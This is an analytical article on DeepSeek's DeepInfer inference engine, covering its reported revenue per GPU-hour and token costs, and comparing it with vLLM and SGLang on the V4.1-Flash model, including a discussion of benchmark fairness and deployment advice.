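DeepSeek published figures from its own service with each of the two DeepInfer releases. According to these figures, the service is fast and could bring in several times what its chips would cost to rent. DeepInfer's contribution is hard to determine because the figures also depend on the model, the chips, the cache and DeepSeek's prices.

### Speed and revenue in October and December

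In October, one cluster served 155 trillion tokens a day and brought in $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices, according to Riley. DeepSeek also reported about 0.4 seconds to the first token and 230 tokens per second. The tokens-per-second figure must be for a single answer, since one busy GPU generates many thousands of tokens per second across all its users.

The December figures cover Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips from 16:00 to 18:00 on 1 December. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) gives the machine's name as the 950DT-PC16 UBL128 and reports an average of 98,000 input tokens per request. DeepSeek compared the results with those of a rival system it didn't name. 赵 suspects it was Nvidia's B200 or GB200, partly because those are the Nvidia chips DeepInfer supports.

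| | October cluster | Ascend 950DT, December | Unnamed rival, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | About 0.4 s | 0.277 s (median) | 0.205 s (median) |
| Tokens per second for one answer | 230 | 138 | Not given |
| New input tokens per second per chip | Not given | 26,000 | 78,000 |
| Off-peak revenue per chip-hour | $38 | ¥117.9 (about $17) | ¥318.1 (about $46) |

*DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rival's response time and the dollar value of the Ascend revenue. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元* (大G看科技, 2026) gives the input speeds and notes that the Ascend revenue assumes an 80% load, which DeepSeek calculated rather than measured.

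On Ascend, nine requests in ten got their first token within 459 milliseconds. That is fast for prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, and the cache explains most of it. 大G看科技 reports that 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache, which leaves about 2,700 new tokens in an average request. At 26,000 tokens per second, one chip can process those in about a tenth of a second, but would need nearly four seconds for all 98,000. Using several chips together could shorten both times, but the full prompt would still take about 36 times as long as the new tokens alone. An operator who installs DeepInfer without a long-term cache shouldn't expect a time to first token close to 277 milliseconds on prompts like these.

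### What does "off-peak" mean?

DeepSeek charges API customers by the token and doubles its prices at busy times. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's report on the model's launch, gives the dollar prices from September, and TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives them in yuan. The last column has the older V4-Flash prices from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

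| Per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak | Off-peak, in yuan | V4-Flash, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 | ¥0.02 | $0.007 |
| New input | $0.15 | $0.30 | ¥1 | $0.22 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 | ¥4 | $0.66 |

These prices were still in effect when DeepSeek released DeepInfer. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, listed the same rates on 19 October and noted that the model update two days earlier had not changed them.

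Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, Monday to Friday. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) states that the December revenue uses off-peak API prices. 卜 took "off-peak" to mean cheap electricity, and 龙 repeated the mistake a day later in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. The mistake is easy to make because Chinese uses the same word, "valley", for both kinds of low rate. It makes the $38 seem to depend on the power bill, when it is calculated at DeepSeek's lowest selling prices.

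Both revenue figures are conservative because they use off-peak prices. Peak prices are twice as high and apply for 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so a service with even traffic would bill about 21% more than the off-peak figure. Traffic is probably heavier in those hours, which would raise the total further. The Ascend snapshot fell entirely within peak hours, so at the prices in effect that afternoon, the ¥117.9 would have been ¥235.8.

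### Revenue is neither cost nor profit

DeepSeek calculated the $38 by multiplying the tokens it processed by its public prices, and 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* describes the result as theoretical billing. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what share of the traffic is paid, so the figure may include tokens that nobody paid for, such as answers to free users of its chatbot.

Some reports have confused revenue with other quantities. An article on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN calls the ¥117.9 a cost and presents Ascend as 63% cheaper than Nvidia's B200. By DeepSeek's account, ¥117.9 is revenue, and each Ascend chip brings in 63% less than a B200.

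龙 reports a profit estimate by Zephyr, an investment researcher who posts on X. Zephyr assumed that 97% of tokens are cached input, 2% new input and 1% output, and that one GPU can process 80,000 new input tokens per second or generate 16,000 output tokens. A million tokens then need 0.25 seconds of GPU time for input and 0.625 for output, and sell for about 1.2 cents. A GPU running continuously could handle about 4.1 billion tokens an hour and bring in $49. Zephyr later replaced the $49 with DeepSeek's own figure of $38, compared it with a GPU cost of $1.50 to $6 per hour, and got a gross margin of 84% to 96%.

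The arithmetic is right, but the margin subtracts only GPU costs, leaving out the storage cluster, the network, engineers' salaries and model development. It also treats all billed revenue as money received. 腾讯科技 uses a hypothetical cost of $10 per GPU-hour to show how much profit depends on paid use. The operator would break even if customers paid for 26% of the $38, and would keep $9 an hour if they paid for half.

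CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, shows how large the omitted costs can be. 腾讯科技 reports that it made a net loss of $626 million on revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after $1.39 billion of depreciation and amortization and $640 million of net interest. DeepSeek's service may well be very profitable, but nobody outside the company can confirm that from revenue alone.

### How large is the cluster?

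DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the number of GPUs in the cluster, but the two October figures can be used to estimate it by dividing daily revenue by 24 and then by $38, the hourly revenue per GPU. An output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one, so the estimate also depends on the mix of tokens, which is unknown.

Suppose the 155 trillion tokens include cached input, and that 95% are cached input, 4% new input and 1% output. This split is an assumption. At off-peak prices:

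- 147.25 trillion cached tokens bring in $0.44 million.
- 6.2 trillion new input tokens bring in $0.93 million.
- 1.55 trillion output tokens bring in $0.93 million.

The total is $2.3 million a day, or about $96,000 an hour, which implies roughly 2,500 GPUs. The next table shows the same calculation for other splits. All four splits are assumptions, though the middle two use the 97.2% cache rate that DeepSeek reported for Ascend in December.

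| Cached input / new input / output | Revenue per day | Implied GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% / 4% / 1% | $2.3 million | 2,500 |
| 96.2% / 2.8% / 1% | $2.0 million | 2,200 |
| 96.7% / 2.8% / 0.5% | $1.6 million | 1,700 |
| 98% / 1.5% / 0.5% | $1.3 million | 1,400 |

A cluster of about 2,000 GPUs would also fit an invitation DeepSeek made when it launched the model. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that the company invited anyone preparing a deployment of 2,000 GPUs with a storage cluster to get in touch. This is only a hint, since the invitation doesn't mention the size of DeepSeek's own clusters.

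The estimate would be badly wrong if the 155 trillion left out cached input. With four new input tokens for every output token, for example, the cluster would earn $37 million a day and need about 41,000 GPUs. The reported speed of the cache storage makes that unlikely. At a 97.2% cache rate, such a cluster would have to load about 44 terabytes of cache per second on average, four times the storage system's reported peak. If the total includes cached input, the 95/4/1 split needs only about 1.5 terabytes per second. (Both sums assume that every cached token comes from that one storage system, at 890 bytes each.)

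### What does a million tokens cost to produce?

An operator can estimate the chip cost of a token with this formula:

cost per million tokens = GPU-hour price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

The denominator is the number of tokens one GPU processes in an hour. 龙 puts the rent of a top GPU at $2 to $4 per hour, and the table below uses $4. The speeds are for DeepInfer on Nvidia's B200 and come from 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, which read them off DeepSeek's published charts. In the generation tests, 64 GPUs shared the experts and each request had a context of 130,000 tokens.

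| Work | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens | Off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading new input | 79,500 | $0.014 | $0.15 |
| Generating, 256 requests per GPU | 27,600 | $0.040 | $0.60 |
| Generating, 64 requests per GPU | 17,900 | $0.062 | $0.60 |
| Generating, 8 requests per GPU | 2,900 | $0.38 | $0.60 |

These figures are lower bounds because they include only the GPU's rent and are calculated for a GPU that is busy the whole time it is rented. If the GPU has work only half the time, each token costs twice as much.

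Even so, the table makes the $38 believable. A B200 that generates 17,900 tokens per second earns $39 an hour from output alone. Each user gets about 280 tokens per second at 64 requests per GPU, and 186 at 128 requests. DeepSeek's 230 is between the two, so if its decode GPUs were B200s and its live traffic resembled the test, each GPU may have been handling around 100 requests.

The bottom row is more relevant to a small operator. With eight requests per GPU, output costs about six times as much to produce as with 64, and the margin between that cost and DeepSeek's price is thin even when rent is the only expense counted. A company with little traffic will probably spend less buying tokens from DeepSeek than generating them, whichever engine it uses.

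The throughput figure in the formula has to cover the same tokens that are being priced. If the 155 trillion tokens came from 2,500 GPUs, each GPU processed about 700,000 per second, and the formula gives $0.0016 per million. That is a valid average for DeepSeek's mix of traffic, but it isn't comparable with another engine's cost per output token, because nearly all the tokens in the average came from storage and needed very little GPU work.

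#### Is Ascend cheaper?

大G看科技 concludes from the December table that an Ascend chip is the better investment if it costs less than 37.1% as much as the rival to buy and run, because it brings in 37.1% as much. DeepSeek didn't publish either cost.

CFi.CN gives monthly rents of ¥90,000 for an Ascend 950DT machine and ¥335,000 for a B200 machine, so the Ascend machine rents for 27% as much. If both machines hold the same number of chips, the Ascend machine would bring in about 38% more per yuan of rent. This evidence is weak because it comes from the article that mistook revenue for cost, and rents can change quickly when export controls restrict supply.

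### How much of this is due to DeepInfer?

In the December comparison, DeepSeek ran the same model on both kinds of hardware, and the rival system earned 2.7 times as much per chip, which gives some idea of how much the chip matters. The gap also depends on the load. In DeepSeek's benchmarks, which used DeepInfer on both chips, Ascend generated 2,700 tokens per second and the B200 2,900 with eight requests per chip. With 256, Ascend reached 9,900 and the B200 27,600. 钛媒体 infers from the 138 tokens per second that the live Ascend service had about 64 requests per chip. At that load, Ascend generates 47% as many tokens as the B200. It processes new input at only about 37% of the B200's speed, whatever the batch size.

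The cache has a large effect too. 大G看科技 calculates that an Ascend chip would earn ¥93.7 an hour reading only new input, and ¥158.8 with 97.2% of its input cached. Both figures assume full load and leave out output tokens, so they can't be compared directly with the ¥117.9. They also assume that cached tokens take no processing time. The chip would earn 70% more in the second case, with the same engine. DeepSeek's long-term cache system, which produces many of the cache hits, is not in the public code.

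DeepSeek attributes its lower costs for agents to the V4.1-Flash model's smaller cache. The smaller cache also benefits anyone who runs the model on vLLM or SGLang.

The revenue figures also depend on DeepSeek's prices. With the 95/4/1 split and V4-Flash's old prices, the same GPUs doing the same work would have earned about $56 an hour instead of $38. A rise in revenue per GPU could therefore come from better software or from higher prices.

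卜 reports that checking fewer drafted tokens raised throughput by 6%, which is the only production figure that isolates one of the engine's features. If revenue rises in proportion to throughput, that feature accounts for roughly $2 of the $38. Overlapped scheduling and wide expert parallelism may well contribute more, but DeepSeek hasn't published revenue with those features turned off.

The figures are still good evidence that DeepInfer works under heavy use. An engine that often crashed or left its chips idle could not keep response times this short while handling 155 trillion tokens a day. The public version should be nearly as fast as the private one. 钛媒体 reports that the release lacks a hand-tuned attention routine found in DeepSeek's internal Ascend code, and that this makes the public code at most 5% slower overall.

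Another company would not necessarily earn $38 per GPU-hour with DeepInfer. *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* (刘, 2026) notes that the savings depend on the operator's hardware, workload and deployment. A fair comparison would require running another engine with the same model, chips, share of cached input and response times.

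## Which engine is fastest on the same model?

There is no good evidence that any engine is clearly the fastest on V4.1-Flash. Developers of SGLang and vLLM each compared their engine with DeepInfer within days of its release, and both reported speeds about equal to DeepInfer's. None of these tests included TensorRT-LLM, and there is no evidence that it can run the model, so we can't rank all four. Its published speeds on other models don't show how fast it would run V4.1-Flash, because those models lack V4.1's shared caches and Engram tables.

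A near-tie among the other three is unsurprising, since they can run much of the same code. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hardware, publishes the exact settings for its V4.1-Flash tests. In Nvidia's high-throughput submissions, vLLM uses DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel for the experts and a version of FlashMLA for attention. Those two kernels do most of the computation. The remaining differences in speed between engines come from scheduling, memory management and how well someone has chosen the settings.

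### DeepInfer's published speeds

The B200 speeds behind the earlier cost estimates, which 钛媒体 read off DeepSeek's charts, are the natural baseline. Prefill ran at about 79,500 new tokens per second per GPU. The decode tests used 64 GPUs, with 130,000 tokens of context per request:

| Requests per GPU | Tokens per second per GPU | Tokens per second per user | All 64 GPUs, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
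| 8 | 2,900 | 363 | 186,000 |
| 64 | 17,900 | 280 | 1.15 million |
| 128 | 23,800 | 186 | 1.52 million |
| 256 | 27,600 | 108 | 1.77 million |

From the top row to the bottom, throughput rises by a factor of 9.5 and each user's speed falls by 70%, so a speed comparison with DeepInfer means little without a batch size. Another engine could be faster than DeepInfer at eight requests per GPU, where short delays between steps matter most, but slower at 256, where memory and arithmetic matter most.

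### What SGLang and vLLM reported in October

SGLang's developers reported parity with DeepInfer on 24 October, four days after its release. vLLM's developers had reported parity in decode a day earlier. These figures come from a news aggregator's summary of the two announcements, which is weaker evidence than the announcements themselves:

| | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Up to 1.04 times DeepInfer's throughput | Unconfirmed |
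| Decode | Tested on 64 GPUs | Parity at batch sizes from 8 to 256 |
| Chips | Four B300s or GB300s for prefill, 64 GB300s for decode | Unconfirmed |
| Expert parallelism in decode | Unconfirmed | 32-way, against 64-way for DeepInfer |
| Prompt lengths | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

SGLang's 4% lead in prefill is too small to matter to most operators. At $4 per GPU-hour, a 4% gain on DeepInfer's 79,500 tokens per second would cut the chip cost of a million new input tokens from 1.40 cents to 1.34, while DeepSeek sells those tokens for 15 cents off-peak. The lead is also smaller than the 6% that 卜 reports for one DeepInfer feature, selective checking of drafted tokens, so changing one setting could reverse it.

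vLLM's batch sizes are almost certainly per GPU. When each chip handles attention for its own requests, eight requests across a group of 32 would leave most chips with none. The range also matches the one in DeepSeek's charts, so vLLM's developers may have compared their own measurements with DeepSeek's published values instead of running DeepInfer themselves.

With vLLM's 32 GPUs, each GPU holds twice as many experts as it would with 64, or about 9 gigabytes of expert weights instead of 4.5. A B200 reads roughly 8 terabytes per second from memory, so reading the weights takes about half a millisecond longer in every step. If a step yields 3.5 tokens per request, the speeds in DeepSeek's charts imply steps of 10 to 12 milliseconds at 8 to 64 requests per GPU. The extra reading would then slow vLLM by about 4% to 6%, though a smaller group also spends less time waiting for its slowest GPU.

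Parity using 32-GPU groups instead of 64-GPU groups is useful to an operator because, at 64 requests per GPU, the smaller group needs only 2,048 requests in progress at once instead of 4,096. But the result doesn't show that vLLM's code is as fast as DeepInfer's in the same layout. Testing that would require running both engines at both group sizes.

The two reports also don't establish that vLLM and SGLang are equally fast. SGLang's published lead is in prefill and vLLM's result is in decode, and the projects may have used different chips.

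### Did the engines compete on equal terms?

#### Chips

SGLang's developers tested on the B300 and GB300, which DeepInfer's stated requirements don't cover. Either DeepInfer runs on those chips anyway, or SGLang's developers compared their own measurements with DeepSeek's B200 figures. If they used the B200 figures, the 4% difference could easily come from the hardware, since the B300 has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

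Tests on older Nvidia chips can't settle the question at all, because there is no evidence that DeepInfer runs on them.

#### Settings

Settings can matter far more than the differences the two projects reported. Decoder replay raised prefill throughput by 37% to 56% in LMSYS's tests, but it was off by default in SGLang at launch. A comparison of DeepInfer with SGLang's defaults that month might have shown a large gap that enabling decoder replay would have closed.

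vLLM's developers measured an even larger effect on the older V4-Pro. By default, one long prompt could take up all the prefill capacity for many steps while short requests waited. On B300s, limiting each long prompt to 512 tokens per step raised total throughput by up to 93% and made answers appear about 2.3 times as fast, though the long prompts took longer to produce a first token. An outsider who benchmarked vLLM with the default setting could have reported about half the speed it can reach.

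The fastest setting is sometimes too unstable to use. Artificial Analysis turned off vLLM's adaptive checking of drafted tokens because it crashes at high concurrency on the B300 and GB300, according to a note in one of the company's B200 setups. A fair test should use the fastest settings that an operator could leave running, even if others finish a benchmark faster.

#### An offline program against a live server

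PyTorchKR compares DeepInfer's offline program with vLLM's server, which also has to receive requests at unpredictable times and stream the answers back. If a tester measures vLLM through its server and DeepInfer through its Python class, vLLM's measured time includes that extra work.

The handicap is probably small at large batch sizes, where the GPU stays busy while the CPU handles the network, but it could be noticeable with a few requests on fast chips. Testers can avoid it by running vLLM and SGLang offline too.

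#### Drafted tokens

Speculative decoding makes speed depend on the text. When the main model accepts more of the guessed tokens, each step yields more tokens, even though the engine and chip are no faster. If two engines are tested on different prompts, the prompts alone can therefore make one appear faster.

One solution is to fix the same acceptance rate for every engine, so that none benefits from luckier guesses. In the throughput tests on AMD's MI355X in vLLM's guide to V4.1-Flash, the engine drafts five tokens but uses a preset average of 3.51 tokens per step, regardless of whether its guesses are right. This makes the generated text useless, so accuracy tests run separately with real checking.

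The resulting speed is useful for comparing engines, but planning a service around it is risky. If an operator's real traffic yielded 2.8 tokens per step, answers would appear 20% more slowly than in the benchmark. The main model tends to accept fewer guesses in agents' sessions than in mathematics or code, so some operators can expect lower speeds than the benchmark's.

Fixed acceptance also hides the benefit of DeepInfer's selective checking, which depends on predicting which guesses the main model will accept. A complete comparison needs one test with fixed acceptance and one with real acceptance.

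#### Cached prompts

Suppose a tester measures prefill with eight copies of the same 8,000-token prompt. An engine with prefix caching can process the first copy and reuse its cache for the other seven. It would then appear up to eight times as fast as an engine with caching turned off, even if both process new text at the same speed.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* addresses a related problem, which is that an engine could reuse caches from the previous phase of the test because agents get the same assignments in every phase. To prevent this, the company adds a newly generated opening to each session. A cache is only valid if everything before it matches, so even a short new opening makes all of the previous phase's caches useless. Later turns of a session can still reuse caches from its earlier turns, as they would in practice.

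#### Interested testers

DeepSeek, SGLang's developers and vLLM's developers each measured their own engine. Each group knows its own engine's settings best and is unlikely to publish a result before that engine looks competitive. Well-funded startups also employ some of vLLM's and SGLang's main developers.

This bias probably makes the rivals look slightly better against DeepInfer than a neutral test would. But a big gap would be hard to hide, because all three engines are public and anyone with a few B200s can check a claim of parity. SGLang's developers also claimed a lead of only 4%. The reports are good enough to rule out DeepInfer being twice as fast on Blackwell, but when engines are within 5% or 10% of each other, they aren't precise enough to tell which is faster.

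### What does AgentX measure?

AgentX is a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents, from about $3 million worth of real use, and appears alongside the firm's other results on its InferenceX dashboard. vLLM's developers describe the sessions in their post about the benchmark:

- The median session has 43 turns.
- The median request has 142,000 input tokens and an answer of 444.
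- More than 96% of input tokens repeat an earlier opening, so an engine can take them from the cache.
- In 44% of sessions, the agent starts at least one subagent, a helper that either continues from the existing conversation or begins a new one.

For this kind of traffic, prefill speed matters more than decode speed. At a 96% cache rate, a median request has about 5,700 new input tokens. At DeepInfer's published B200 speeds, with 64 requests per GPU in decode, prefilling them would take 71 milliseconds of one GPU's time, nearly three times the 25 milliseconds needed to decode the 444-token answer. For a chatbot that answers a new 1,000-token prompt with 500 tokens, decode would take longer, at 28 milliseconds compared with 13 for prefill.

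SGLang's prefill lead would therefore be worth more to an agent company than to a chatbot company, but even for agents it would save less than 3% of total GPU time. (These sums use median requests and leave out the time to load caches, so they are only a rough guide.)

AgentX also tests much more than the engine, because the operator has to keep caches between turns, choose how many GPUs do prefill and send each request to the right GPU. vLLM's developers tried several rules that balanced the load among GPUs, and all of them did worse than sending each session back to the GPU that had served it. Moving a session to a less busy GPU meant copying its cache, which took up memory that other requests could have used.

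The public version of DeepInfer would be a poor fit for this benchmark. Even with a server added, DeepInfer would have no cache store, so it might have to process all 142,000 tokens of a request instead of 5,700, about 25 times as many. The result would mostly reflect the absence of the parts that DeepSeek withheld.

#### How AgentX counts tokens and cost

AgentX's main measure of throughput is total tokens per GPU-second, including cached input. Its cost measure is total tokens per dollar, based on the cost of owning and running the hardware. Both figures are very high for agents because most of the tokens need little computation.

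vLLM's result for V4-Pro is a useful example of the units, although it can't stand in for V4.1-Flash. Twelve GB300s served 256 sessions at once and processed 83,000 total tokens per GPU-second, at a hardware cost of $27.72 an hour. That works out at $0.0077 per million tokens. If 96% of those tokens came from the cache and only the rest counted, the same run would cost $0.19 per million. Nothing about the engine differs between the two figures.

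vLLM's developers also calculate that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, would cost 106 times as much for the same tokens. That compares the hardware cost of one model with the retail price of another, so it is no help in choosing an engine.

Their post came out on 8 September, just before V4.1-Flash, and covers V4-Pro, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3. No engine has a confirmed AgentX cost per token for V4.1-Flash.

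#### Which V4.1-Flash entries exist?

vLLM's guide links its V4.1-Flash settings to InferenceX tests on two kinds of chips. On the GB300, one test setup has four GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode. On AMD's MI355X, another has four GPUs and between one and 32 agent tasks at a time, using recorded sessions from SemiAnalysis. These entries document vLLM setups that other people can repeat. They do not compare vLLM with DeepInfer, and whether DeepInfer has any AgentX entry is unconfirmed.

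SemiAnalysis says that InferenceX records how public software and settings perform, however good or bad, because the firm wants to track improvement over time. An engine's entry on the dashboard therefore may not use the best possible settings. A low score soon after a model's release may only mean that nobody has tuned the engine yet, and a high score can come from tuning for the particular traffic used in the test.

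The guide's recommended settings for AgentX-like traffic on two MI355Xs are an example of such tuning. The engine runs only four requests at a time with 16 clients, or eight with 32, and the others wait in a queue. Each running request gets more of the chips' capacity, so its answer appears faster once it starts. A speed measured only from the first token onward would leave out the wait. vLLM's developers warn against using these limits as general defaults.

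### Artificial Analysis's tests

AA-AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis's hardware benchmark, also uses agent sessions. It sets the model's reasoning to the maximum and limits each response to about 16,000 tokens so that a model stuck repeating itself doesn't distort the results. It records the time to first token and the speed of the answer separately for every request.

The setups for V4.1-Flash on Nvidia chips include these, all of which run vLLM:

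| Chip | GPUs | Arrangement | Submitted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 8 | 4 for prefill, 4 for decode | Nvidia |
| Vera Rubin | 12 | 4 for prefill, 8 for decode | Nvidia |
| Vera Rubin | 8 | All work on one request at a time | Nvidia |
| GB300 | 4 | Prefill and decode together | Nvidia |
| GB300 | 22 | 6 for prefill, 16 for decode | Nvidia |
| B300 and GB200 | 2 or 4 | Prefill and decode together | Nvidia |
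| B200 | 2 or 4 | Prefill and decode together | Artificial Analysis |
| H200 | 4 or 8 | Prefill and decode together | Artificial Analysis |
| H100 | 8 | Prefill and decode together | Artificial Analysis |

The benchmark uses the same engine throughout, so it compares chips. But Artificial Analysis used vLLM 0.31.0 on the B200, 0.32.0 on the H100 and 0.33.0 on the H200, so differences between those chips' results could partly come from the software. Nvidia's Vera Rubin setups include patches or tuning that are not public, while its GB300 setups use public software.

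A test setup with two MI355Xs has bounded replay turned off, as vLLM's guide once recommended. The guide now leaves it on for AMD chips, so AMD's prefill speed in that test is probably lower than an operator could get today.

All these setups use the model's September weights. The October update should barely change the time each step takes, since the model has the same structure. It could still change a benchmark's results, because the main model may accept more or fewer drafted tokens, and DeepSeek reports that the new weights give shorter answers. Shorter answers would let a company finish more tasks per hour even if tokens per second stayed the same.

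### Why 848 tokens per second isn't the speed of the system

EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* reported in November that one agent received 848 tokens per second on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. That is three times the 280 tokens per second that DeepInfer gives each user with 64 requests per GPU. Both figures are speeds for a single agent or user, not total output, so they don't show that the rack or its software is three times as productive.

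The 848 tokens per second came from one session. DeepInfer's 64 B200s would generate 1.15 million tokens per second across 4,096 users at the slower speed, about 1,350 times as many. Nearly all of that gap comes from batching, since the differences in chips and number of GPUs can explain only a tiny part of it.

A system can answer one request very quickly by using several GPUs at once. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across the GPUs, which all work on the same token, so each GPU reads only its share. This shortens every step but leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. SGLang's guide therefore has separate setups for low latency and high throughput, and one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin setups reserves eight GPUs for one request.

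EconoTimes doesn't say how many of the rack's GPUs the session used. If it used four, as Nvidia's low-latency GB300 setup for Artificial Analysis does, each GPU generated 212 tokens per second, compared with 17,900 for DeepInfer. At $4 per GPU-hour, generating a million tokens would cost $5.24, compared with six cents for DeepInfer. If the session used all 72 GPUs, a million tokens would cost $94. Some customers would pay for that speed, such as a trader whose agent has to react within seconds, but paying for it would make no sense for summarizing documents overnight.

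The figure doesn't help rank the engines either, because EconoTimes doesn't name the tester or the engine. It does show how quickly results go out of date, since it is 42% higher than the 596 tokens per second that one agent had reached on the same rack about a month earlier. The model, the software and the way the tester used the hardware could each have contributed to the increase. In a separate low-latency test on InferenceX, V4.1-Flash reached 1,205 tokens per second with a compiler from Together AI, a company that hosts models.

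Gains of that size make the October comparisons provisional. vLLM went from version 0.31.0 to at least 0.33.0 by late November, and DeepSeek's December release improved DeepInfer on Ascend. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the comparison on Nvidia chips with newer versions.

### A test that could rank three of the engines

DeepInfer, vLLM and SGLang all run V4.1-Flash on the B200, so an independent tester could compare them fairly without waiting for DeepSeek to release a server:

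1. Use the same B200s, the October weights and the latest stable version of each engine, all in offline mode.
2. Give every engine the same prompts, each with a different opening, and measure prefill and decode separately.
3. Run decode with 8, 64 and 256 requests per GPU, first with the same expert-parallel width for all three and then with the width each project recommends.
4. Let each project's developers choose the other settings and publish them.
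5. Fix the number of accepted drafts in one run, then repeat with real checking and score the answers.

Running the engines at matched widths in step 3 would compare their code, and running them at the recommended widths would show the speed an operator can get. Scoring the answers matters because bounded replay and lower-precision caches can both raise speed while reducing accuracy. A convincing test would also repeat each run several times, because a 4% lead could be smaller than the variation between runs.

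## Who should use DeepInfer, and who should use one of the others?

Because the speeds are so close, the choice depends mostly on which chips an operator has, which models it wants to run and how much software it can write itself. Most organizations should start with vLLM or SGLang.

According to Global Times, DeepSeek wants DeepInfer to help software developers and enterprises with large-scale inference, but the practical audience is much smaller. An enterprise's engineers have to write a server before the public code can answer user requests, and few enterprises have enough traffic to fill a system of the size DeepSeek recommends.

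| User | Where to start | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider with hundreds of Blackwell GPUs | vLLM or SGLang, then a trial of DeepInfer | Similar speed, far less to build |
| Operator of Ascend 950 machines | DeepInfer | Only documented support for V4.1-Flash on these chips |
| Company that needs a working API this month | vLLM or SGLang | Built-in server |
| Team with several model families or AMD chips | vLLM or SGLang | DeepInfer runs one model and has no AMD version |
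| Nvidia-only enterprise that wants vendor support | TensorRT-LLM for models it supports, Dynamo with vLLM for V4.1-Flash | No evidence that TensorRT-LLM runs V4.1-Flash |
| Researcher who needs repeatable output | DeepInfer on B200s or GB200s | Batch-invariant mode |
| Researcher with large offline batches | Whichever engine already runs on the available chips | All three engines that run V4.1-Flash can do this |
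| Developer of another engine | DeepInfer, as a source of code | Open license, kernels for two chip families |

### Operators with large clusters

A cloud provider is the closest match to DeepSeek, but it doesn't need DeepSeek's 128-GPU layout. In the tests behind vLLM's guide, 18 B300s served 3,584 simultaneous agent clients, and 40 GB300s served 9,888. (Not all of these clients were receiving text at once. The settings for the 18 B300s, for example, allow at most 1,344 requests in decode at a time.) A provider can add blocks of this size as its traffic grows. With smaller blocks, a GPU failure also disrupts fewer other GPUs, because all the GPUs in an expert-parallel group depend on one another.

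DeepInfer is worth considering when V4.1-Flash makes up most of the provider's traffic and the GPUs are B200s or GB200s. On 500 GPUs at $4 per hour, a 5% speed advantage would save $73,000 a month, enough to pay a few engineers. Nobody has shown that DeepInfer has such an advantage, so the provider should replay some of its own traffic offline on each engine before it builds anything.

The case for DeepInfer is much stronger on Ascend 950 machines. Their operators can start from code that DeepSeek uses to serve its customers, though they still have to write the server and the cache store. Until those are ready, they could serve the older V4-Flash through vLLM's Ascend plugin.

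### Teams that need a service soon, or several models

Baseten recommends vLLM to anyone who wants to set up a model server quickly and get solid performance on almost any open model, which suits a company with a deadline. SGLang would also work, and a team that already knows one of the two has little reason to switch.

Even a mature engine takes some work to deploy. Modal, a cloud company, publishes an example of serving V4-Flash with SGLang that applies an unmerged fix by hand because the draft model was overwriting stored state incorrectly. On the single-GPU DGX Station, vLLM spends 75 to 90 minutes tuning its kernels on the first start. Later starts take about seven minutes if the operator saves the tuning results. vLLM's developers recommend testing a new deployment with one text request and one image request, since a text request never reaches the vision encoder.

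Both engines run on many kinds of chips. SGLang also lists support for accelerators from the Chinese company Moore Threads and has a trial plugin for Amazon's Trainium.

AMD owners should check speeds before choosing an engine, because a model that runs on launch day may run very slowly. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* tracked the speed of the larger V4 model on AMD's MI355X. Each GPU produced 20 tokens per second one day after the model's release, and 2,256 after another 25 days and 31 sets of code changes. But each user got only 9.4 tokens per second, and the improvements were on a side branch of SGLang's code.

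For V4.1-Flash on AMD, vLLM's guide has more recent settings, some of which use more memory to gain speed. On the MI325X, faster decode kernels increase the memory used by the weights from about 99 to 170 gibibytes per GPU. That still leaves room to cache 11 million tokens, but the kernels help only when a step has seven requests or fewer.

### Enterprises that want Nvidia's support

An enterprise that uses only Nvidia GPUs may prefer TensorRT-LLM because Nvidia maintains it. This is reasonable if the GPUs are recent and the engine supports the enterprise's models. Baseten finds that TensorRT-LLM offers few performance benefits on smaller or older GPUs.

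For V4.1-Flash, a better guide is Nvidia's own Vera Rubin test setup for Artificial Analysis, which runs Dynamo with a patched vLLM. SemiAnalysis urged Nvidia in *InferenceX v2* to assign more engineers to vLLM and SGLang alongside its own engine. An enterprise that pays for support should ask Nvidia which versions of vLLM its contract covers, because the patched test build may not be one of them.

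### Researchers and developers of other engines

Repeatable output is the best reason to run DeepInfer on Nvidia chips. SGLang has made only part of V4.1-Flash's computation repeatable. The model carries four parallel copies of each token's hidden state and mixes them in every layer, and LMSYS reports that SGLang calculates the mixing proportions in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. SGLang's decoder replay prevents the engine from recording hidden states for the whole prompt, so a researcher who studies them should turn it off.

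Large offline jobs are a weaker reason to use DeepInfer. Suppose a researcher wants 200-token summaries of 100,000 documents, each 10,000 tokens long. DeepSeek's API would charge about $162 off-peak. At DeepInfer's published speeds, the job needs about four GPU-hours, or $15 at $4 an hour. But three hours of setup on eight GPUs would cost another $96, not counting the researcher's time. Self-hosting makes more sense for a job many times larger, or for documents that can't leave the organization.

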